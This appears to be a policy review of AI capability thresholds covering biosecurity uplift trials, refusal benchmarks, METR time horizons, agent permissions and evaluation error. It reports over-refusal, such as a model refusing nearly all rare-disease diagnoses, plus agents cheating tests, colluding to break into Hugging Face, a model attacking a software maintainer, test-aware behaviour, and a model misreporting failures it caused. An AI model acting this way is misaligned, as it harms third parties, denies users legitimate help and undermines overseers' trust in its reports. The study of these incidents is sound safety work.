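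A request for help can look much the same whether its purpose is medical or hostile. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three requests, and each set poses the same protein-design task for three different targets. In one set, the requests are for proteins that bind tightly to a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and a bacterial toxin on the US government's list of dangerous agents. Even the toxin request may be defensive, because a protein that binds to a toxin can sometimes neutralize it.

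The benefits of this knowledge are already substantial. Weidener and colleagues describe a laboratory in which GPT-5 directed six rounds of experiments while people only prepared and handled the supplies. The experiments cut the cost of one method of making proteins by 40 percent.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros et al., 2026) argues that only a tiny fraction of biological knowledge, such as methods for obtaining dangerous pathogens or evading the controls on them, could help cause a catastrophe. If so, a regulator could restrict that fraction and keep nearly all the benefit. But the paper also describes that fraction's boundary as a gradient, and much useful research lies close to it.

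GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* points out that AI lets more people attempt advanced experiments, including hobbyists and staff at poorly funded laboratories with little safety training. Accidents could therefore increase even if the number of attackers does not.

### Information, skill and materials

A would-be attacker has to know what to do, have the laboratory skill to do it, and get the equipment and biological materials. A model that answers questions helps directly with the first requirement. It can help with the second by coaching, but it can't supply the equipment or materials.

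Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that is hard to write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, argues that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. SecureBio is a biosecurity research group that also created BioTIER.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring small volumes of liquid | Days with supervision, weeks without |
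| Carrying out a written procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

These estimates come from the experience of SecureBio's scientists. In their view, the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills.

Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting past each of the three barriers, independently, so the overall chance is 1 in 1,000. A model that raises the first chance to 90 percent raises the overall chance to 9 in 1,000. If governments then tighten control of materials so that the third chance falls to 1 percent, the overall chance drops to 0.9 in 1,000. Physical barriers can therefore keep the absolute risk low even though the model still multiplies it by nine. When people disagree about the danger,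 sometimes one side is talking about the absolute risk and the other about how much the model multiplies it.

### A trial with real laboratory work

The largest test of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other group could use only the internet.

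Everyone worked independently for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, where staff gave them goals but no instructions. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

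The interval is too wide to support the conclusion many people drew from this, that AI doesn't help. If the true success rate with the internet alone is 6.6 percent, the rate with models could be anywhere from 1.6 to 17 percent. One more success in the group with models would have made the two rates almost equal.

The trial is good evidence against a fivefold or tenfold effect on this sequence of tasks, but it does not exclude the effect that the researchers designed it to detect. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them, a ratio of about 2.1, which is inside the interval. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong records of prediction, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These forecasters expected a ratio of about 2.3, which is also inside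 the interval. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few participants succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Partial progress is a more sensitive measure. The group with models got further at 21 of 22 recorded steps, and 68.8 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. After seeing the data, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including two outside the main sequence, and estimated a ratio of 1.42 for a typical task, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The main result, calculated separately, has the same upper end.) Mid-2025 models most likely helped a little.

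In the trial, people who used the models more did not clearly do better at growing cells, though that comparison was imprecise.

### A study on computers found much more

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, found a large effect. The study gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with models and with only the internet. The other 47, who could program, did coding tasks under one condition or the other.

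Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to more than 17 percent with them. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. On a test of practical virology, novices with models scored 27.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for novices without them and 22.2 percent for experts who had no AI. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

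The two studies measured different things. In the computer study, an expert had written a precise question, and a novice could pass it straight to the model. Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, so the result partly measures the models' own ability. In the laboratory, the novices had to work out what to ask, notice when an answer was wrong, and do the procedures by hand. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

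Models made no difference in only one test, in which Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper for the problem. People without models scored 58.2 percent, slightly above the 53.4 percent of those with them. Much of the models' benefit in the other tests may therefore have come from helping people find the right information. This result is less reliable than the others because the instructions contained errors and the models refused some requests.

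### How much of the skill barrier was bad advice?

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at SecureBio and the policy research institute RAND, reexamined the notebooks and chat records from the laboratory trial. They found that hand skill is not the only barrier left when people can get information from AI.

For the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them before doing any bench work. The original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them, about 21 percent, completed the task, which suggested that the rest had failed because of poor bench technique. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began their last attempt with a plan that could have worked, and 41 percent of those 29 succeeded.

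That figure probably overstates how easy the bench work is, because people who found a correct plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, at least some of the failures that looked like a lack of skill came from wrong advice, which better models can fix much more easily than poor laboratory technique. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and cope better with badly worded questions.

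### What is known about the models of late 2026

Both studies tested models that are now more than a year old. Evidence on newer models is mixed and comes mostly from developers' own tests, government evaluations and simulations.

OpenAI's safety report for GPT-6.2 Astra describes an exploratory test from Sequitur Research that simulates several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without help. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it does not yet know what result would be concerning, so the test can't yet show whether a model is too dangerous. Two experts in pandemic science also tried to get new ideas for threats from a version of the model with its restrictions removed, and judged it weak at inventing them.

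The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, also found uneven progress. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), models did better on biology questions but still struggled to carry out a complete DNA design task.

Newer models can also do some of the work themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* says that AI agents can increasingly run specialized biological design software on their own, and that experts can use the agents to try far more designs than before. If robots take over more of the bench work, an attacker's lack of manual skill will matter less.

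A new laboratory trial would be the best check, but Marshall and colleagues point out that such trials are slow and expensive. The 2025 trial was also too small. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without a model, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times the 2025 number, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling. Detecting a tripling would take about 100 per group, so a trial of the original size might be enough if newer models help as much as some people fear.

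### What it costs to draw the line by topic

A developer can stop a model from discussing certain subjects instead of limiting how much biology it knows. BioTIER tests this approach with 542 prompts, which fifteen experts wrote in three tiers: 249 on the narrow topics most relevant to a catastrophe, 149 on research that verified scientists should be able to discuss, and 144 on biology that should be open to everyone. A model gets one score for refusing prompts in the first two tiers and another for answering those in the third.

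Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models, and SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) has since followed newer ones over time.

| Model and date | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first half of 2026 | 5.6% | 98% or more |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, first half of 2026 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.7, early October 2026 | 88.5% | 97–99% |
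| Grok 4.7, early November 2026 | about 80% | 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October 29, 2026 | about 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, November 5, 2026 | about 99% | 56.7% |

In one week, Claude Opus 5.5 went from answering about 54 of the 144 benign prompts to answering about 82. SecureBio traced the change to the filters around the model, so the model's knowledge of biology probably stayed the same. The October filters had been blocking about 28 harmless prompts with no safety benefit that the test could detect. Much of the lost usefulness therefore came from poorly targeted filters, which a developer can improve without accepting more danger.

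Ten of the 24 benign themes were deliberately set close to the boundary, so Opus 5.5's 43 percent refusal rate does not apply to ordinary biology questions. The test also counts any substantive answer, whether or not it is correct or useful to an attacker. A model that scores 99 percent on the hazardous prompts still answers about four of them, and it would offer poor protection if those four were the most dangerous. Marshall and colleagues found one hazardous theme on which most of the 52 models answered every prompt, including prompts that stricter models might have been expected to refuse.

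A model that refuses more requests is not always better at telling dangerous ones from safe ones. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability by subtracting the share of benign requests a model refuses from the share of dual-use requests it refuses. A model that refuses everything scores zero. Grok 4.20 scored highest of the 19 models, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65 percent lower than earlier versions, without refusing more of the dual-use requests.

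Filters often react to wording. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tested AI agents on research tasks, found that a suspicious keyword could trigger refusal of a harmless task, while a hazard hidden in a data file went unnoticed. A rule based on topic therefore restricts people most when they describe their work openly.

A badly aimed filter can block legitimate medical questions. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) asked four models to diagnose 1,122 cases of rare disease. Claude Fable 5 refused 99.4 percent of them. Many were inherited childhood disorders such as phenylketonuria, which has no obvious connection with weapons. The older Claude Opus 4.8 refused none and ranked the correct disease first in 27.4 percent of cases. Fable 5 also refused 17.4 percent of questions from a medical exam, although it was at least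 as accurate as the other models on those it answered.

Because of the filter, the more capable model was less useful on these tasks than the less capable one. A regulator looking for the point where more capability starts to reduce net benefit would have to separate the effects of a model's knowledge from those of its safeguards.

Strict filters also protect less when other models will answer. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1 gave substantive answers to 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models about a way to remove human cells from patients' samples before DNA sequencing. Opus 5.5 refused, while two open models wrote reports that an expert graded at 85 percent. This was a single question, but it shows that a refusal can hinder research with little gain in safety when the information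 is available elsewhere.

Whether a strict line does more good than harm depends on how many requests are benign and how many are hazardous. In November, Opus 5.5 refused about 41 more of every 100 benign prompts than Grok 4.7 did, and answered about 19 fewer of every 100 hazardous ones. If both kinds of request were equally common, the stricter filter would be better as long as answering a hazardous request did more than about twice as much harm as refusing a benign one. With 10,000 benign requests for every hazardous one, the hazardous answer would have to do more than about 22,000 times as much harm. An answer that made a pandemic possible would easily do that much, but one that the attacker could get from another model might not.

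### Has AI already reached the dangerous level?

Zhang and colleagues think AI may already be reducing the need for expertise, historically one of the main barriers to biological weapons. Nearly 90 percent of their participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70 percent of whom thought AI already makes the development of a biological weapon meaningfully more likely or will within two to three years. Because that figure combines the two views, it doesn't show how many experts think AI has already made it more likely.

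Evidence from actual use is harder to interpret. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five cases in which people used its models for work that could have supported biological weapons. Two involved research to make dangerous viruses more potent, which scientists also do to prepare for pandemics. In *Anthropic report* (2026), the physician Céline Gounder found the cases very worrying and pointed to gaps in the law. Anthropic said the cases did not show an imminent threat from its models, but did show that groups linked to hostile states were getting around its access controls.

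Others think that physical barriers are still the main obstacle. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient. The laboratory trial gives them some support. Even with equipment and materials provided and eight weeks to work, about 94 percent of participants failed to complete the main sequence. A real attacker would also have to set up a laboratory and obtain the materials, but might have more time, more motivation or some training.

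Jia and colleagues reply that basic laboratory skills are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and high school students learn to engineer bacteria. The trial partly supports their claim, since more than half of the novices without AI taught themselves to grow cells. But if so many people already have the basic skills and biological attacks are still rare, something else must be limiting attacks, such as a lack of intent, materials or more advanced knowledge. Helping a novice reach the level of a biology graduate would then add less danger than the novice studies seem to imply, unless the few people who want to cause harm are mostly untrained.

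The dangerous level of capability therefore depends on who is using the model. A novice may benefit most from correct, patient instructions, which the models of 2026 seem better able to give. A trained biologist already has the skills those instructions teach and would need help with problems that few experts can solve. A model could pass one of these levels and remain well short of the other, and a single biology score would not show which one it had passed.

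## How much autonomy is too much?

A model that can work alone requires less skill from its user, so autonomy increases both the help and the danger from its other abilities. Regulators have to distinguish autonomy as a capability, meaning how long a task the model can finish unaided, from autonomy as a permission, meaning what people let the model do without asking, such as sending email or spending money.

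The permissions given to an agent (a model that acts through software tools) don't always match its capability. A company can restrict a very capable agent to writing drafts, while a careless user can give a weak one access to a bank account. Permissions seem to be widening. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that people increasingly entrust agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. Capability and permission also overlap a little, because a model can do more when it is allowed to use better tools. In late 2024, the best agents on one set of programming problems had an average success rate almost 40 percent higher than the best model with a minimal set of tools.

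### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known measure of autonomy as a capability is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. The average of their successful times (a geometric mean) becomes the length of the task. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to its successes and failures:

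P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^β]

P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. METR (2026) shows that the task length for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). The table applies this formula to a horizon of 40 hours, with two invented values of β.

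| β | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 10 hours | 24 minutes |
| 0.5 | 40 hours | 2.5 hours | 15 seconds |

Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised usually cares more about the last column than the first. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, and those tasks would have to be very short.

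An agent with a 40-hour horizon would also typically need much less than 40 hours for a 40-hour task it can complete, because agents tend to be several times faster than people on such tasks. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average, and its odds on individual tasks can be far from even. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

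### Can the tasks still measure the strongest models?

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons were doubling about every seven months. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

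The newest figures rest on weaker measurements than the old ones. METR (2026) reported in January that only 31 of the 228 tasks in the previous set took people eight hours or more, and it considers results above 16 hours on that set unreliable. The update added much longer tasks, but most of their human completion times are estimates.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June, is the most recent model with a published interval on the older set. It often cheated by exploiting flaws in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, and its result depends almost entirely on how METR counts those attempts.

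| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust. The usual method makes sense for estimating benefit, since a customer who wants a working program gains nothing from a model that fakes one. It may be wrong for estimating harm, because finding flaws in a test environment takes some of the same skill as breaking into a computer.

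The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. But if the human completion times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or a little over four months of progress at the current pace. A regulator could tolerate that error when planning ahead, but it would matter a great deal to a company whose model is close to a legal limit.

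Hours are also an uneven scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that models went from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Dividing a time horizon by 10, as toxicologists do with doses, would therefore give a wider safety margin at some horizons than at others.

Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that software can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the OpenAI and Google horizons at about 16 and 9 minutes. Some of the gap probably arises because METR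 measures a task by how long it would take a newcomer, while an employee who already knows the project might finish the same work in a fraction of the time.

Models are weakest at tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI tests for its staff to use, and the staff found none of the designs useful. Models are improving at this task too. Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

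### The benefit depends on how much checking remains

The Remote Labor Index is closer to a measure of benefit, because it uses real freelance projects that clients paid for. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark and reported a score of 2.5 percent for the best agent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The benefit of autonomy shows no sign of leveling off over that range.

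A client still has to find out which 41 percent of the projects are good. Suppose a project takes a person 10 hours, checking the agent's version takes 2 hours and catches every failure, and the person redoes the failures from scratch. At a success rate of 2.5 percent, using the agent saves an average of 0.25 hours of work per project but adds 2 hours of checking, a net loss of 1.75 hours. At 41.3 percent, it saves about 2.1 hours per project after checking. The net benefit of handing over a whole task can therefore be negative when an agent's capability is modest and positive when it is higher, whereas regulators worry about capabilities that help at modest levels and endanger at high ones.

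The client could skip the check and save more time. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, this saves time overall only if an unnoticed failure loses the client less than about 13 hours of work. The threshold rises to 50 hours at 95 percent and 210 hours at 99 percent. As agents improve, they fail less often, but it also becomes sensible to check only the most important work, so people catch fewer of the failures that remain. Agents therefore get wider permissions as they become more capable, even if nobody decides on a policy.

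Agents can't yet take over the checking themselves. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models tended to rely on first attempts and to prefer their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on average than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Models with similar capability scores can therefore need quite different amounts of checking.

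### Two incidents in July 2026

Evidence of harm comes mostly from tests that went wrong. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and published the findings in August. According to the summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be working in isolation, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

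The agents' most common reason for joining was to learn how the test scored them so they could trick it. They did not appear to want to harm Hugging Face, and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of the activity came from an unreleased OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent. The investigation covered one week and excluded the extent of the security breach, so it is better evidence of why the agents acted than of how much damage they did.

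That same month, the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cybersecurity safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no harm resulted. When the researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often, although it often said such an attack would be harmful when they asked it separately. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

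Newer Claude models, which are usually more capable, attacked less often in the replay, so harm did not simply rise with capability. But they also wrote more often that they were being tested, and a model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave worse elsewhere.

### Disposition as a second variable

A graph of harm against capability leaves out what the model tends to do. The expected number of harmful acts by agents is the number of tasks, times the chance that an agent attempts something harmful, times the chance that the attempt succeeds. Capability mainly affects the chance of success, while the model's disposition mainly affects the chance of an attempt. The figures below are invented.

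| | Tasks | Harmful attempts | Attempts that succeed | Harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| Stronger, better-behaved model | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 60% | 60 |
| The same stronger model, in wider use | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 60% | 600 |

The stronger model is safer per task, but people trust it with more tasks and the total goes up.

An agent's disposition may not be fully separate from its usefulness. The investigators called the main model in the Hugging Face attack a "highly-persistent internal model." Persistence helps an agent debug a program for hours, but it plausibly also makes the agent more likely to look for a way around a barrier when it should stop.

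A model's tendency to misbehave is also hard to measure. To be 95 percent confident that a model attempts something harmful in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a tester would need about 30,000 realistic trials without an incident. A clean record could even be a bad sign. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR urged companies to investigate the motives behind such behavior and how training produced them, according to The Decoder. Until companies can explain this, a regulator has little basis for assuming that one model's good behavior will carry over to the next.

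METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol focused on capability because METR thought limited capability was still the more important barrier to a catastrophic loss of control. The two incidents are consistent with this, since neither came close to a catastrophe, but they show that whether smaller harms occur already depends on the model's disposition.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Companies treat the automation of AI research as a danger in its own right, although the work itself is ordinary programming and experiments. Anterola and colleagues base their limits for cyberattacks and biological weapons on expected harm, but they don't use that method for automated research because such research could worsen many kinds of harm, including loss of control and concentration of power. They instead propose a threshold based on the pace of progress, which involves measuring how fast AI is improving,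 establishing the earlier trend, and checking whether a new model breaks it.

Faster research brings each level of AI capability sooner without changing the benefit or harm at that level. New medicines arrive earlier, but so do models that can help with weapons, and regulators and defenders have less time to prepare. If a country expects to have 24 months to improve its defenses before models reach some dangerous level, doubling the speed of progress cuts that to 12.

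METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt to measure the effect. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, the country in the example would have between 8 and 18 months. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

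The cause of the speedup is less certain than the speedup itself. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence that AI was responsible. Much of what METR saw had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't judge for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Research includes choosing what to study, so the models' weak judgment is a reason to expect a bottleneck eventually, but it has not prevented the acceleration so far.

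METR's conclusion carries some extra weight because its staff had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Its earlier checks also had mixed results. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, and in June it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress.

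A threshold based on pace has a delay, because confirming a trend break takes months of data. It also works only if developers include the models they use internally. Mowshowitz notes that someone judging by public models alone could still argue that there was a single jump and no lasting acceleration.

### Graded permissions or a ceiling on capability

A regulator could limit autonomy by capping what models can do, or by setting how much they may do unsupervised according to what could go wrong. Graded permissions might look like this:

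| What the agent may do | Example | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Draft a payment | A person carries out every action |
| Act after approval | Send the payment once someone agrees | A person sees each action first |
| Act freely on copies | Rewrite a copy of a company's software | People can discard the copy |
| Act freely on live systems | Pay suppliers | Spending caps and later review |

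The right level of autonomy depends on the cost of a mistake. If approving an action costs a dollar in staff time and the agent makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 actions, approval is worth requiring when the mistake would cost more than $10,000. The same agent can then work freely on a spreadsheet but need a signature for a large payment.

A ceiling can't make that distinction. One low enough to exclude GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours, would also exclude GPT-6 Astra and probably Claude Fable 5.2, and these models account for most of the gain on the Remote Labor Index. A ceiling would also be hard to enforce fairly, because one of 50 hours would allow GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counts as failure but ban it if cheating counts as success. Nor would a ceiling restrict a weak agent that has access to a bank account.

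The Mythos 5 test supports using permissions, since the same model could not have reached the software project without internet access. The Hugging Face break-in is evidence against them, because those agents did things they had no permission to do. Permissions protect people only if the agent cannot break through the barriers that enforce them. A ceiling avoids this problem because it does not rely on barriers or good behavior. Permissions for single agents may also fail to limit what hundreds can do together, and nobody can enforce them on a model whose weights anyone can download.

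Capability still matters under a system of permissions because it determines how strong the barriers have to be. Isolation that contains an agent with a one-hour time horizon may not contain one with a 40-hour horizon. A regulator could therefore require stronger proof of containment as capability rises, without banning the capability itself.

Automated AI research is the hardest case for this approach. The company that grants the permission also gains from widening it, and the agents work on the company's computers, where customers and regulators can't see them. A limit on how much research models may run without human review would need inspectors with at least the access that Anthropic gave METR and a broader right to publish what they find.

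## How accurately can a model's capability be measured?

A rule that requires stronger containment as a model's capability rises depends on measuring that capability. Developers and government testers usually do this by giving the model a set of tasks and counting how many it completes. The score can differ from the model's true capability for several reasons, and more of the same testing reduces only the error due to chance.

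| Source of error | Effect on the score | Does more of the same testing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few tasks or runs | Too high or too low, by chance | Yes |
| An AI judge with preferences of its own | Too high or too low | No |
| Weak elicitation | Too low | No |
| Test questions in the training data | Too high | No |
| A test that models have maxed out | No information above the maximum | No |
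| A model that recognizes the test or underperforms on purpose | Usually too low | No |
| Tasks that differ from the real danger | Too high or too low | No |

### Too few tasks

Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least 70 percent of a certain kind of hacking task. A tester picks 50 such tasks at random, and the model completes 30 of them, or 60 percent. The standard error is

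√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 46 to 74 percent. The score is below the 70 percent line, but the true success rate may be above it. A line at 50 percent would be no easier to enforce, because the interval includes 50 percent too. A model with a true success rate of 75 percent would score below 70 percent on about one test in six.

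Halving the margin of error takes four times as many tasks. With 200 tasks, the margin is 6.8 points either way, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,300 tasks.

Long, realistic tasks are expensive to write, so testers often repeat the ones they have. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, normally runs each task 10 times. Repeating tasks reduces uncertainty less than adding new ones. Suppose a model always completes 22 of 50 tasks, never completes 12, and has an even chance on the other 16, for an average score of 60 percent. Running each task ten times instead of once shrinks the margin of error only from 13.6 points to 11.4, because most of the uncertainty is about which tasks happened to be in the test. The same 500 attempts on 500 different tasks would shrink it to 4.3. AISI allows for this by calculating its standard errors from the differences between tasks, instead of counting every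 attempt as separate evidence.

### Judges with preferences

Software can check whether a hacking task succeeded, but not whether a laboratory protocol is good. Testers often have another AI model grade such work, and that judge may consistently give one model's style higher scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured the effect on four benchmarks. With 30 items and one judge, the test could reliably distinguish two models only if they differed by at least 0.58 to 1.24 points on a 5-point scale, depending on the benchmark.

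On three of the four benchmarks, a single judge could not reach the usual standard of reliability with any number of extra items, because error from a judge's preferences shrinks only as the number of judges grows. On the fourth, AlpacaEval 2, two judges with 30 items did as well as one judge with 153. The exact figures depend on the set of judges considered, and they may not carry over to dangerous capabilities, since AlpacaEval 2 rates ordinary chat answers. But adding a second judge takes little work compared with writing 123 more tasks.

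### Weak elicitation

A test shows what the testers got out of a model, which may be less than someone else could get. The difference is called the elicitation gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites a 2024 METR result in which the choice of elicitation mattered much more than the model version on certain agent tasks.

The best recent measurements concern how long testers let a model work, which they usually limit in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. When AISI raised the limit on a set of cybersecurity tasks, about 8 percent of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took as many as 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically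 underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives a similar gain, about 22 percent, for a set of hard academic questions. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, also concluded that testers need high token limits to see what recent models can do.

An increase of a quarter would take the model in the example from 60 percent to 75 percent, past the regulator's line, without any change to the model.

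This matters most when a developer uses a low score to argue that a model is safe. Shah and colleagues describe how Google DeepMind defines a capability at which misuse could occur, matches it to a score on a set of tasks, and treats a lower score as evidence that the model needs no extra safeguards. They call it naive to argue simply that attackers will fail if the company's own testers fail, because an attacker may put in much more effort. To compensate, they give testers extra advantages when testing safeguards. Capability tests could similarly allow a far larger budget than most attackers could afford.

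AISI thinks its own results may be too low for related reasons. It often can't fine-tune the models (train them further on the task), doesn't use as much computing power as it could, and doesn't always build special tools for the agents.

Having AI run the tests may not solve the problem. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes asking GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set the models' token limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

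### Leaked questions and maxed-out tests

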